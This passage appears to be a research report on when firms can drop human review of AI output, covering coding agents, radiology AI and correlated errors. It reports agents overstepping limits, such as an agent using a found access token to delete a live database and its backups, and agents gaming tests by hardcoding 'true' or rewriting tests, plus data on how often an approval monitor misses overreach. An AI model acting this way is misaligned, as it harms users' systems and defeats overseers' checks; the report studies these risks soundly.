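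At a rate of 0.8%, a firm whose agents take 10,000 actions a day would have about 80 irreversible ones, few enough for people to check each properly. If the firm could reliably identify those 80, its reviewers could concentrate on the actions that rollback can't undo. In the study, however, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, probably because approving every step becomes impractical in a long job.

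### What the approvals are worth

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Gomes and McPeak describe the same problem at Cursor.

The 93% figure doesn't prove that the review is a formality. If 7% of the requests were bad and users refused exactly those, their record would be perfect. The test described earlier is stronger evidence, since paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Together, the two results suggest that users refuse many requests for reasons other than danger and approve many dangerous ones.

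Anthropic's answer is to let a second model approve actions, as in that test. Whether an action needs approval depends largely on whether it can be undone. The agent can read files without a check because reading changes nothing, and it can edit files inside the project because version control lets people inspect and undo the edits. Commands that affect things outside the project, such as deleting shared files or sending data elsewhere, go to the second model. That model sees the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision.

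The system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had approved it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request has not given it permission to overwrite the project's history.

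Anthropic therefore still wants careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure. A person who reads each command carefully might do better than the system, but few people keep doing so after a hundred harmless requests.

### Controlled studies of speed

The time agents save is what a firm gains by using them. In the largest trials, three randomized trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large firm, developers with an AI assistant completed about 26% more tasks. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that the gain was concentrated among junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

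METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks agents can finish, got the opposite result in early 2025. Experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had sped them up. Later that year, METR started a new trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the original trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), while new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

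METR doesn't trust the new figures because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks likely to gain most. METR thinks the real speed-up was probably larger, but a lower pay rate and developers who ran several agents at once also made the results harder to interpret.

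These trials tested AI assistance for programmers who remained in charge, so they don't measure what happens when nobody reads the code. The studies are also hard to compare. Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in their systematic review, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, and found that a typical study used only five. They conclude that AI assistants can support productivity but that the evidence is too fragmented for a simple answer across all settings.

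### Whether code that passes its tests is good enough

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) directly tested the weakness of automatic checks. The SWE-bench Verified benchmark uses real problems from open-source projects and scores an agent's solution by running tests. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written changes from three of those projects. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

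The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Even after METR used this figure to adjust for inconsistent reviewers, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere or did not solve the problem.

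For a firm thinking of dropping review, the reasons for rejection matter more than the overall rate. Bad style does little harm at first, though it does some later, while a change that breaks other code could stop sales immediately. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR found that it improved on its predecessor mostly in code quality. The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the faults. The study is therefore good evidence that code can pass tests without being acceptable, but it gives a poor estimate of how often current agents fail.

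The maintainers also rejected nearly a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted. Some of this may be because they lacked their usual automatic tools, but it suggests that human review is a noisy standard too.

### Review as the bottleneck

Addy Osmani, a software engineer, points out that programmers could once read code faster than their colleagues could write it. Agents have reversed this. Suppose each member of a five-person team can review six changes a day, and the team used to produce 25. If agents raise that to 50, the backlog grows by 20 a day. The team can hire more reviewers, limit the agents' output, spend 40% less time on each review, or merge some changes unread. The last two options reduce human review without anyone having judged that the code no longer needs it.

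Something like this seems to be happening. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, collects data from several companies. The largest set, from the software analytics company Faros AI, follows 22,000 developers as their teams moved from low to high use of AI:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Incidents per pull request | Up 243% |
| Defect rate per developer | From 9% to 54% |
| Median duration of a review | Up 442% |
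| Pull requests merged with no review | Up 31% |

Teams with disciplined engineering practices did no better than the rest. Another company, CodeRabbit, compared 320 open-source pull requests written with AI with 150 written by people alone. The AI group had about 1.7 times as many problems overall and 1.5 to 2 times as many security problems. GitClear, a code analysis company, found that daily AI users produced about four times as much code as non-users but were only about 12% more productive than they had been a year earlier.

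Osmani warns that Faros and CodeRabbit sell products for this market. The teams also weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so those under pressure to ship quickly may have both adopted AI and cut corners. The 31% is a rise in unreviewed merges, which could still be a small share of all merges. Even so, the increases in incidents per change and review time are what one would expect if agents wrote code faster than people could check it.

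Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. This may be because better models leave fewer bugs. But the mix of users and tasks also changed over those months, and people don't start sessions to fix bugs they haven't noticed.

### Teams that ship code nobody has read

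Some teams have removed human code review on purpose. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes a five-month experiment at OpenAI in which agents wrote every line of a software product. Three engineers, later seven, directed them. The agents produced about a million lines of code and 1,500 merged pull requests, in what Lopopolo estimates was a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand. People could review the changes but did not have to, and other agents did almost all of the reviewing.

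The team put its effort into the agents' working environment instead of reading code. Each agent could start its own copy of the product, use it as a customer would and read its error logs. An agent fixing a bug recorded one video of the failure and another of the product working. Automatic checks blocked any change that broke the rules on which parts of the code could depend on which others. People chose the work, turned users' comments into criteria for success and judged the results.

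The agents also copied bad patterns that were already in the code. At first, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They then wrote down their standards as rules and had agents regularly look for violations and propose fixes. Lopopolo says nobody yet knows whether such a system stays coherent over years, and warns against assuming the approach will work elsewhere without similar investment.

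StrongDM, a security software company, went further and banned people from reviewing code. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) explains that ordinary tests were not enough because agents took shortcuts, such as writing a program that always returned "true" to pass a narrow test. Agents could also rewrite a test to suit the code. The team therefore wrote "scenarios", which describe what a user wants to do from start to finish, and often stored them outside the code. A model judges what share of the attempts would probably satisfy the user.

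The team also built working copies of outside services, including Slack and Google Docs. It can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these copies and test failures that would be dangerous on the real services. McCarthy says that such copies used to be too expensive to consider building, and that agents made them affordable.

Both teams tested what the code does instead of reading it, which is the redesign view in practice. Their accounts are evidence that a small team can build a working product this way, but neither gives a defect rate or compares the result with reviewed code. OpenAI's product was an internal test version with hundreds of users, so an error would have done little harm. StrongDM's choice is harder to defend on the five conditions because the company sells security software, and a flaw in it can expose every customer that relies on it. Scenarios that describe what a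 user wants also cover little of what an attacker might try.

Outside commentators have raised related doubts. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that the approach upends how we assign responsibility for what software does, and that regulators are not prepared for it. The programmer Martin Fowler's website carries a commentary on OpenAI's experiment, also titled *Harness Engineering*, which says that good automatic checks should direct human attention to where it matters most and need not aim to eliminate it.

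### Two agents on live systems

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

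Railway, the company that hosted the database, gives its side in a post by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in a file on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the account. The agent decided that deleting a storage volume would help with an unrelated problem and sent the command directly to Railway's system. Anyone who deleted the volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a command sent by a program took effect at once. The backups also disappeared from view.

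Railway recovered the data and then extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made by programs. The delay is better than a permission prompt in one respect, because it still works if the person is tired or absent. But someone must notice the deletion within two days, which is easy for a live database and harder for an archive that people open once a year.

Lost data can't always be fully recovered. Antipov (2026), on the Russian news site SecurityLab, reports a case from July in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data.

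The cause of the other well-known case is in dispute. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services let the company's Kiro coding agent make changes to a system that customers used. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption, according to The Standard's summary of a Financial Times report. Amazon blamed a person's mistake in setting access permissions, not AI, and said the same could have happened with any tool. It said the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions.

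Both explanations can be true. The permissions let the agent do the damage, and the agent chose a drastic action that its users had apparently not expected. Amazon's response is more informative than the argument over blame. Its new safeguards included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, one example of a firm adding human review after an error, as the supervision view predicts. The response wasn't a general retreat from AI, however. After a separate set of outages in its retail business in March 2026, Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools. It said one of those outages involved an engineer who followed bad advice from an AI tool, but AI-written code caused none of them.

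We can't estimate from these cases how often agents damage live systems, because nobody knows how many similar jobs went well. The cases do show that whether losses stay limited depends on the environment an agent works in. Version control protected the code at all of these companies, but it didn't protect a database that an agent could reach with a powerful access token.

### First of many fields, or an exception

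Coding could be an early example of what will happen in other office work. The share of Claude Code sessions devoted to writing documents or analyzing data rose from about 10% to 20% between October 2025 and April 2026, and Anthropic suggests that the tool may be a preview of where knowledge work is going. Other fields might also build their own testing tools much faster than programmers did, because agents can make tools that used to be too expensive, such as StrongDM's copies of outside services.

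There are also good reasons to see software as a special case. A program can run thousands of times on a test computer before it affects anyone, and it will usually behave there much as it does for customers. Anthropic similarly argues in its February study that people can test code by running it, but that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take as much expertise as producing it. The company considers it an open question whether other fields will follow software's path.

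Programmers also habitually keep old versions of nearly everything, unlike most other workers. In October 2026, an agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release, according to *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware). Better storage could have prevented that loss, so other fields can copy this part of software's advantage.

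Even in software, people still make most of the decisions about what to do, which are the hardest to check. The manager of the online shop, for example, still has to say which time zone customers want. In a typical Claude Code session, the user makes about 70% of such decisions, and the agent makes about 80% of the decisions about how to do the work.

Software looks like the first of a limited group of fields. The most likely to follow are those where an agent can do the work on a copy first and the result reliably predicts the real one. A bookkeeping agent can reconcile last month's accounts on a copy of the ledger, and a person or program can compare the totals with the bank's before the real ledger changes. An agent negotiating a supply contract has no copy of the supplier to practice on, or at least none that would show how the real one will behave in a dispute two years later.

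## Radiology, where AI met many of the conditions and did not replace radiologists

Years before coding agents existed, many people expected radiology to be one of the first skilled jobs to be automated. Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, predicted that computers would replace them within five years, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology*. Hinton said people should stop training radiologists.

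Hospitals have trained more radiologists. In 2025, US programs offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology, as Deena Mousa reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, and radiologists earned an average of $520,000, over 48% more than in 2015. In 2026, the number of places rose to 1,241, and programs filled 97.6% of them, according to RT Medical's *Match Day 2026*. Average pay was $571,000 in a 2026 survey, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology among top specialties for pay, compensation growth*. The number of applicants has fallen 14% since 2023, perhaps partly because students worry about AI, but there are still about 1.4 applicants for each place.

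Hinton's prediction about jobs was wrong, but that doesn't settle whether a person still needs to review each image. A hospital could let software report half its X-rays and still hire more radiologists for everything else. About three-quarters of the 1,400 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by early 2026 were for radiology, but very few hospitals have so far removed human review from any images.

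### Image reading on the five conditions

The table scores one common task, reading a screening mammogram, which is an X-ray that looks for breast cancer in women without symptoms.

| Condition | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time for review | Not met | A screening result can wait for days, though a suspected stroke can't |
| High volume | Met | The UK alone carries out about 2.1 million breast screens a year |
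| Small bounded loss | Not met | A missed cancer can cost a life |
| Fast outcome feedback | Mostly not met | Further tests soon expose a false alarm, but a missed cancer may surface years later |
| Standardized inputs | Partly met | The images are digital, but scanners, settings and patients differ |

Image reading therefore fits the conditions less well than its reputation suggests. It looked easy to automate because the images were digital and plentiful and researchers could score a model against expert readers, but these features don't make mistakes less harmful or quicker to discover.

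The review calculation shows how much the size of the loss matters. In a large Swedish trial, about 8 women in 1,000 had a cancer that doctors found at screening or within the next two years. Suppose software working alone missed a fifth of these cancers, a radiologist would catch a quarter of the misses, and each miss did $200,000 worth of harm. The software would then miss cancer in about 0.16% of women, a slightly lower error rate than the machine's in the earlier card-payment example. But review would be worth $80 per mammogram, compared with six cents per payment. If a reading costs $20, the hospital should keep the radiologist.

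The same calculation favors skipping human review of the safest images. If the software could pick out a group of mammograms with only a 0.01% chance of a missed cancer, reviewing each one would be worth $5 but still cost $20. In practice, radiologists read nearly all of the safest images too, although the conditions alone would lead us to expect hospitals to automate those and keep people for the rest.

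### Accuracy at a new hospital

One possible reason AI has not replaced radiologists is that hospitals can't trust the software's measured error rate. In 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and many later models have beaten people in tests. But Mousa reports that accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on images from other hospitals. Among models that went through US approval in 2024 and had a disclosed number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from a single hospital.

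Test images are also cleaner than real ones. Developers usually leave out pictures that are blurry, dark or taken at an odd angle, and cases that experts disagree on. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding because the staples leave bright streaks on the image. Such images don't meet the standardized-input condition, because a digital file format doesn't control what is in the picture.

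Most of these models also look for only one finding in one type of image. About 60% of them target stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of US imaging. A radiologist reading a chest scan for a suspected clot may also notice a tumor, which a clot detector would miss. Newer models that handle both images and text can cover a wider range of findings and image types, but a hospital would still need to test them on its own patients.

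### The institutional explanation

The rival explanation is that radiologists still read images because of the rules on licensing, payment and malpractice insurance, whatever the task is like. A hospital needs a report signed by a licensed doctor. Insurers cover the doctor who signs it, and payment rules are written for work done by doctors. Under such rules, a hospital would still need a radiologist even if a machine could read images perfectly.

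The US FDA divides imaging software into assistive and autonomous tools. Assistive tools require a licensed physician to read the image and sign the report, and their makers only have to match tools already on the market. Autonomous tools need no physician, but their makers must also show that the software will reject any image it can't read reliably, such as one that is blurry or comes from an unusual scanner. A retrained model needs new approval. Most makers therefore have good reason to choose the assistive category, even if their software might work well without a physician.

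Malpractice insurance is a second barrier. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of US malpractice payouts, according to Mousa, and contracts now often cover only interpretations that a licensed physician has reviewed. The insurer Berkley has an "Absolute AI Exclusion", and similar exclusions exist outside medicine. A hospital that replaced its radiologists with AI could save their salaries but might have to pay malpractice claims for missed cancers itself.

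Payment rules have influenced hospitals' use of software even when it did not help. In 2001 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying radiologists about $7 extra per mammogram if they used an early form of computer-aided detection. By 2010, radiologists used such software on about 74% of US mammograms. In a study of 430,000 mammograms at 43 clinics, the seven clinics that adopted it carried out 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

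The early software could also make radiologists worse at finding cancer. In a 2004 trial, 20 specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a second group who read the same images without prompts found 68%. The gap was widest when the software had missed the cancer, probably because doctors took the absence of a prompt as reassurance. So human review can become less useful even when a rule requires a doctor's signature.

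In Britain, the law directly bans autonomous reporting. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence in the United Kingdom* that radiation safety rules require a human operator to sign every report. The ban holds despite a 30% shortfall in radiologists and an estimated 330,000 X-rays that have waited more than 30 days for a report. This shortage makes delays more harmful, which should make hospitals keener to automate.

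### IDx-DR, a system that works alone

IDx-DR is one of the few systems that the FDA lets work without a doctor reading the image. It examines photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage that can cause blindness. The patient must be an adult never diagnosed with the disease. The clinic must supply two photographs of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, centered on the correct part of the eye. If glare, a small pupil or poor focus spoils them, the software must stop and refer the patient to an eye specialist.

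Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, also provides product liability insurance and an indemnity. If the clinic follows the approved instructions and the software gets a diagnosis wrong, the company covers the clinic's damages. This solves the clinic's insurance problem but doesn't reverse a patient's loss of sight.

IDx-DR fits both explanations. Regulators and insurers clearly mattered, since the product needed approval and someone to bear the liability. But its maker won approval by narrowing the task until it fit the conditions better. The limits standardize the inputs. The disease also usually develops over years, so a later eye examination may catch a case the software missed.

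The strict legal rules behind the institutional explanation are partly a response to the task itself, in which losses can be large and feedback is slow. The FDA sets a higher bar for autonomous software because a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. Insurers fear large payouts for the same reason.

### What the breast screening trials found

The rules would make little difference if software alone read images much worse than radiologists do. Breast screening offers the best evidence on how the two compare. Many European programs have two radiologists read every mammogram, so researchers can replace one with software and still keep a person on each case.

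The Swedish trial, MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring up to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) followed up on the cancers that screening missed.

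| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no significant rise in false alarms. This is strong evidence that AI can replace much of the second reading. The benefit to patients is less certain. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the following two years, and that reduction could be due to chance. Many of the extra cancers would therefore have stayed hidden for more than two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might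 never have caused harm.

MASAI also shows that feedback is so slow that a hospital waiting for complete results will be judging an old version of the software. The first women joined in April 2021, and Gommers and colleagues published the count of missed cancers in January 2026. Meanwhile, the software had changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared the trial's version with a newer one on Norwegian data. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but it did not give the top score to any more of the cancers that screening had missed.

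At least one radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing full automation by comparing AI alone with two radiologists on the same women's mammograms. AI alone found 98% as many cancers as the two radiologists, with a confidence interval from 93% to 104%, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. This is the best single result for the institutional explanation, because accuracy at finding cancer can't explain why that program keeps both radiologists.

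Another option is to send only the riskier images to a person. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a study of 30,724 Norwegian examinations in which this would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. The UK does 2.1 million screens a year, according to the government's *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*. If each is read twice, radiologists now find 6 cancers per 1,000 women, and the Norwegian results held, the UK would save about 2.9 million readings a year and miss about 340 cancers. At $20 a reading, it would save roughly $173,000 for each missed cancer. Few health ministers would want to defend that in public, even if the money saved more lives elsewhere and the software found some cancers that radiologists now miss.

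The UK is now running a larger trial, EDITH. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), the official registration, gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centers. The trial randomly assigns whole clinic days to one of three methods:

- **Standard screening.** Two human experts read each mammogram.
- **AI as second reader.** One expert reads the mammogram, and AI then looks for cancers the expert may have missed.
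- **AI first.** AI rates the mammogram, and one expert reads it if the risk is low or two if it is high.

The researchers want to know whether either AI method finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women without calling back more than two extra women. Recruitment had begun by early December 2026, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Women can join until November 2028, and the researchers will count missed cancers for three years after screening, so the full count can't be ready before late 2031. At least one person will read every image, so even a good result won't show whether AI can work alone.

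### Software that reports normal chest X-rays

Chest X-rays come closer to full automation because many show nothing wrong. Software reports those as normal, and a radiologist sees only the rest. The European Union has allowed one product, from the company Oxipit, to do this.

Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies. On average, the software could take 42.3% of X-rays off radiologists' lists, and it flagged 97.8% of abnormal X-rays. They conclude that such systems are ready for use and that regulation often holds them back.

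The studies vary too much for the averages to mean much. In an Indian study of about a million X-rays, the software cleared 99.8% of them but missed a third of the abnormal ones. In another study, from visa screening centers in the United Arab Emirates, it cleared 71.5% and missed 3.8% of the abnormal ones. A hospital can have software clear almost any share of its X-rays if it accepts enough missed abnormalities.

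The only large study under real working conditions comes from Russia, and its lead author has the same name as the review's lead author. The software cleared 54.8% of 575,549 X-rays from preventive checks and missed 290 abnormal ones, about one in every 1,100 it cleared. In the review's figures, another 45% of all the X-rays were correctly flagged as abnormal, with no false alarms. That is hard to believe for preventive checks, since the review itself gives the usual rate of abnormal chest X-rays as 1% to 20%. If only 5% were abnormal, the software missed about 1% of them, which is still good but about ten times the miss rate implied by the review's figures.

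Even the meaning of "normal" depends on the patient. Nash and colleagues note that an X-ray that is normal for an older patient with lung disease might be alarming in a healthy young person. A smoker who is coughing and losing weight may need a more detailed scan even if the X-ray is clear. They also note that without radiologists, hospitals would lose their usual way of finding errors and would need people to read a random sample of X-rays. Patients may also object. In a survey by the UK's Royal College of Radiologists, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5% supported letting it work alone.

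### The head of New York's public hospitals

In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulations changed. He wanted AI to read mammograms first and radiologists to check only the abnormal ones, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*. The heads of two other New York hospital systems were also enthusiastic.

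One of them, David Lubarsky, said that for women not at high risk, a negative result from his system's AI is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. But in MASAI's AI group, about 15 women in 10,000 developed a cancer within two years that screening had not found, although a radiologist had read every image. Lubarsky's patients may differ from the Swedish women, but the gap is more likely because his figure leaves out cancers that had not yet been detected. A hospital that relied on such an early figure would greatly underestimate the value of having radiologists review the images.

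Radiologists responded angrily. Mohammed Suhail, who practices in San Diego, said that AI-only readings would immediately cause harm and death. The Swedish results don't support such a broad claim about screening mammograms, though they provide little evidence about complex scans. Jack Brunner, director of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, disputed the financial case. Radiologists and their staff cost less than 1% of the department's $9.2 billion budget, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, so replacing them would not solve its financial problems. Still, 1% would be $92 million a year, which many managers would want to save.

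In *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, Seth argues that the main problem is that AI vendors refuse to accept responsibility for diagnoses. Seth is a radiologist who works for a company that sells AI to radiologists, so he has a stake in radiologists keeping their jobs. IDx-DR's indemnity is also an exception to his claim. But he is right that a change in the law would not be enough for Katz's plan, because someone would also have to agree to pay for missed cancers.

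### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Regulators can relax human review in stages when the stakes are lower. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

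This is graduated autonomy, and the list of treatments limits the harm much as a refund cap does. The thresholds would be far too low for cancer screening. If physicians found no serious errors in the first 100 patients, they could be 95% confident only that the error rate was below about 3%. After 500 patients with no serious errors, the limit would be about 0.6%. That may be good enough for a skin cream that could cause a rash, but 0.6% is nearly four times the rate of missed cancers in the mammogram example.

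### How much each explanation accounts for

Growing demand for scans explains most of what happened to radiologists' jobs. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI cut their reading by 44%, as in MASAI, it would save about 16% of their total time, and a 19% rise in demand for scans would use up that saving. US imaging per insured patient grew 60% between 2000 and 2008, or about 6% a year, so at that pace the saving would last three years.

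When hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists at one Vancouver hospital became 27% more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans, and nobody lost a job. Faster results led doctors to order more scans. But the estimate that radiologists spend 36% of their time reading images is old and comes from hospital staff. For a radiologist who works from home and spends 90% of the day reading images, demand would have to grow tenfold to offset full automation of that work.

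Law and insurance seem to be the main reasons a person still reads the simplest images, such as low-risk mammograms and clear chest X-rays. Software performs well enough on some of these that hospitals would probably have started to drop review if the law and insurers had allowed it. Complex scans fail several of the conditions for full automation, which is probably enough to explain why people still read them. Errors cause large losses and take years to surface, and hospitals lack a reliable error rate for their own patients. Demand doesn't explain why a person still reads each image, and a shortage of radiologists should encourage automation.

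Radiology is weak evidence that firms will choose to keep supervising AI, because Katz's remarks suggest that some hospitals would drop review if the law let them. Countries that let Oxipit's software work without a radiologist offer a better test. If hospitals there can get insurance but still have radiologists read the X-rays that the software marks as normal, the task itself is the obstacle to automation. If the hospitals drop that review within a few years, the rules were preventing hospitals elsewhere from doing the same.

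## How correlated errors turn many small decisions into one large loss

Many small decisions can go wrong together, just as one defect in imaging software can affect many patients. A refund agent that can lose at most $100 per customer can still lose $100 million, a sum few firms could afford, if it makes the same mistake with a million customers. How much a firm loses in a bad week depends on whether its errors tend to happen together.

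### The arithmetic of joint error

Suppose a firm makes N decisions, each with a chance p of being wrong, and each wrong decision costs l. The firm expects to lose N × p × l in total, whether or not the errors are correlated. The spread around that figure depends on ρ (rho), the correlation between errors in any two decisions, which is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if the decisions are either all correct or all wrong.

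The variance of the loss from one decision is p(1 − p)l². The total has N terms of this kind, plus 2ρp(1 − p)l² for each of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs of decisions. The variance of the total loss is therefore

N p(1 − p) l² [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

A million decisions with an error rate of 0.1% and a loss of $100 per error have an expected total loss of $100,000. The standard deviation of that total is about $3,200 if errors are independent, but about $316,000 if the correlation between each pair of errors is 0.01. Such a small correlation has a large effect because a million decisions form about 500 billion pairs, and each pair adds to the variance.

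A firm's losses normally become more predictable as it makes more decisions, but correlation between errors removes most of that benefit. With a pairwise correlation (ρ) of 0.01, a million decisions spread the risk only about as well as 100 independent ones, and another million would barely help.

The standard deviation is also a poor guide to how bad the worst day could be. Both patterns below have an average loss of $100,000 a day and a correlation of about 0.01.

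| Pattern | Loss on an ordinary day | Loss on a bad day | Frequency of bad days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent small faults | $0 | $1.1 million | One day in 11 |
| A rare large fault | $90,000 | $10.1 million | One day in 1,000 |

A firm with the rare large fault has a 61% chance of getting through its first 500 days without a bad one. Its records would then suggest that its errors were independent and that it could expect to lose about $90,000 every day. So a firm can't rely on its own history to measure the correlation. It also has to look for things that could make many decisions fail at once. Three have already occurred in financial markets: a faulty program, similar strategies, and systems that react to each other.

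### One faulty program

In 2012 Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how one faulty installation caused the firm to lose over $460 million. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In 2003 the firm stopped using a router feature called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. A counter stopped that code once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the system and did not retest the old code. In 2012 it wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange service and reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

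The service opened on August 1. Orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started the old code, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The average trade was about 100 shares. These small losses all had the same cause and averaged about $115 a trade, close to the $100 in the example above.

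Human monitoring did not help at Knight. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior employees saw a large position building up, but their monitoring tool didn't display the firm's limits or sound an alarm. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, so those servers began running the old code too.

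The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the account to anything that could stop orders. Knight built up positions of about $6.65 billion, at an average rate that would have passed the limit in about a second. Ten months earlier, leftover test data had cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without considering whether other systems could send bad orders. It paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule on pre-trade checks (SEC, 2013).

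A firm's agents can fail in the same way because they share a model, instructions and tools. If someone introduces a mistake when rewriting a refund policy, every agent that reads the policy will repeat it, starting with the next customer.

### Similar strategies at different firms

Firms can also fail together even when each has its own software and none of it is faulty. In August 2007, a group of hedge funds that chose shares with mathematical models lost between 5% and 30% of their value, most of it within days. These funds bought some shares and bet against others so that market-wide movements would largely cancel out. The S&P 500 rose on both August 7 and August 8, so a fall in the market did not cause the first losses.

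*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) suggests that one large fund had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. Its sales pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds also owned. Those funds' losses triggered their rules for cutting risk, and their sales pushed prices down further.

To test the idea, Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy that bought the previous day's worst-performing shares and bet against the best. It lost 6.85% over three days, then regained 5.92% on August 10, leaving a loss of only 0.43% for the whole week. A fund that had borrowed enough to hold four times as many shares would have lost about 27% in those three days. If it had then sold to limit further losses, it would have missed much of the recovery.

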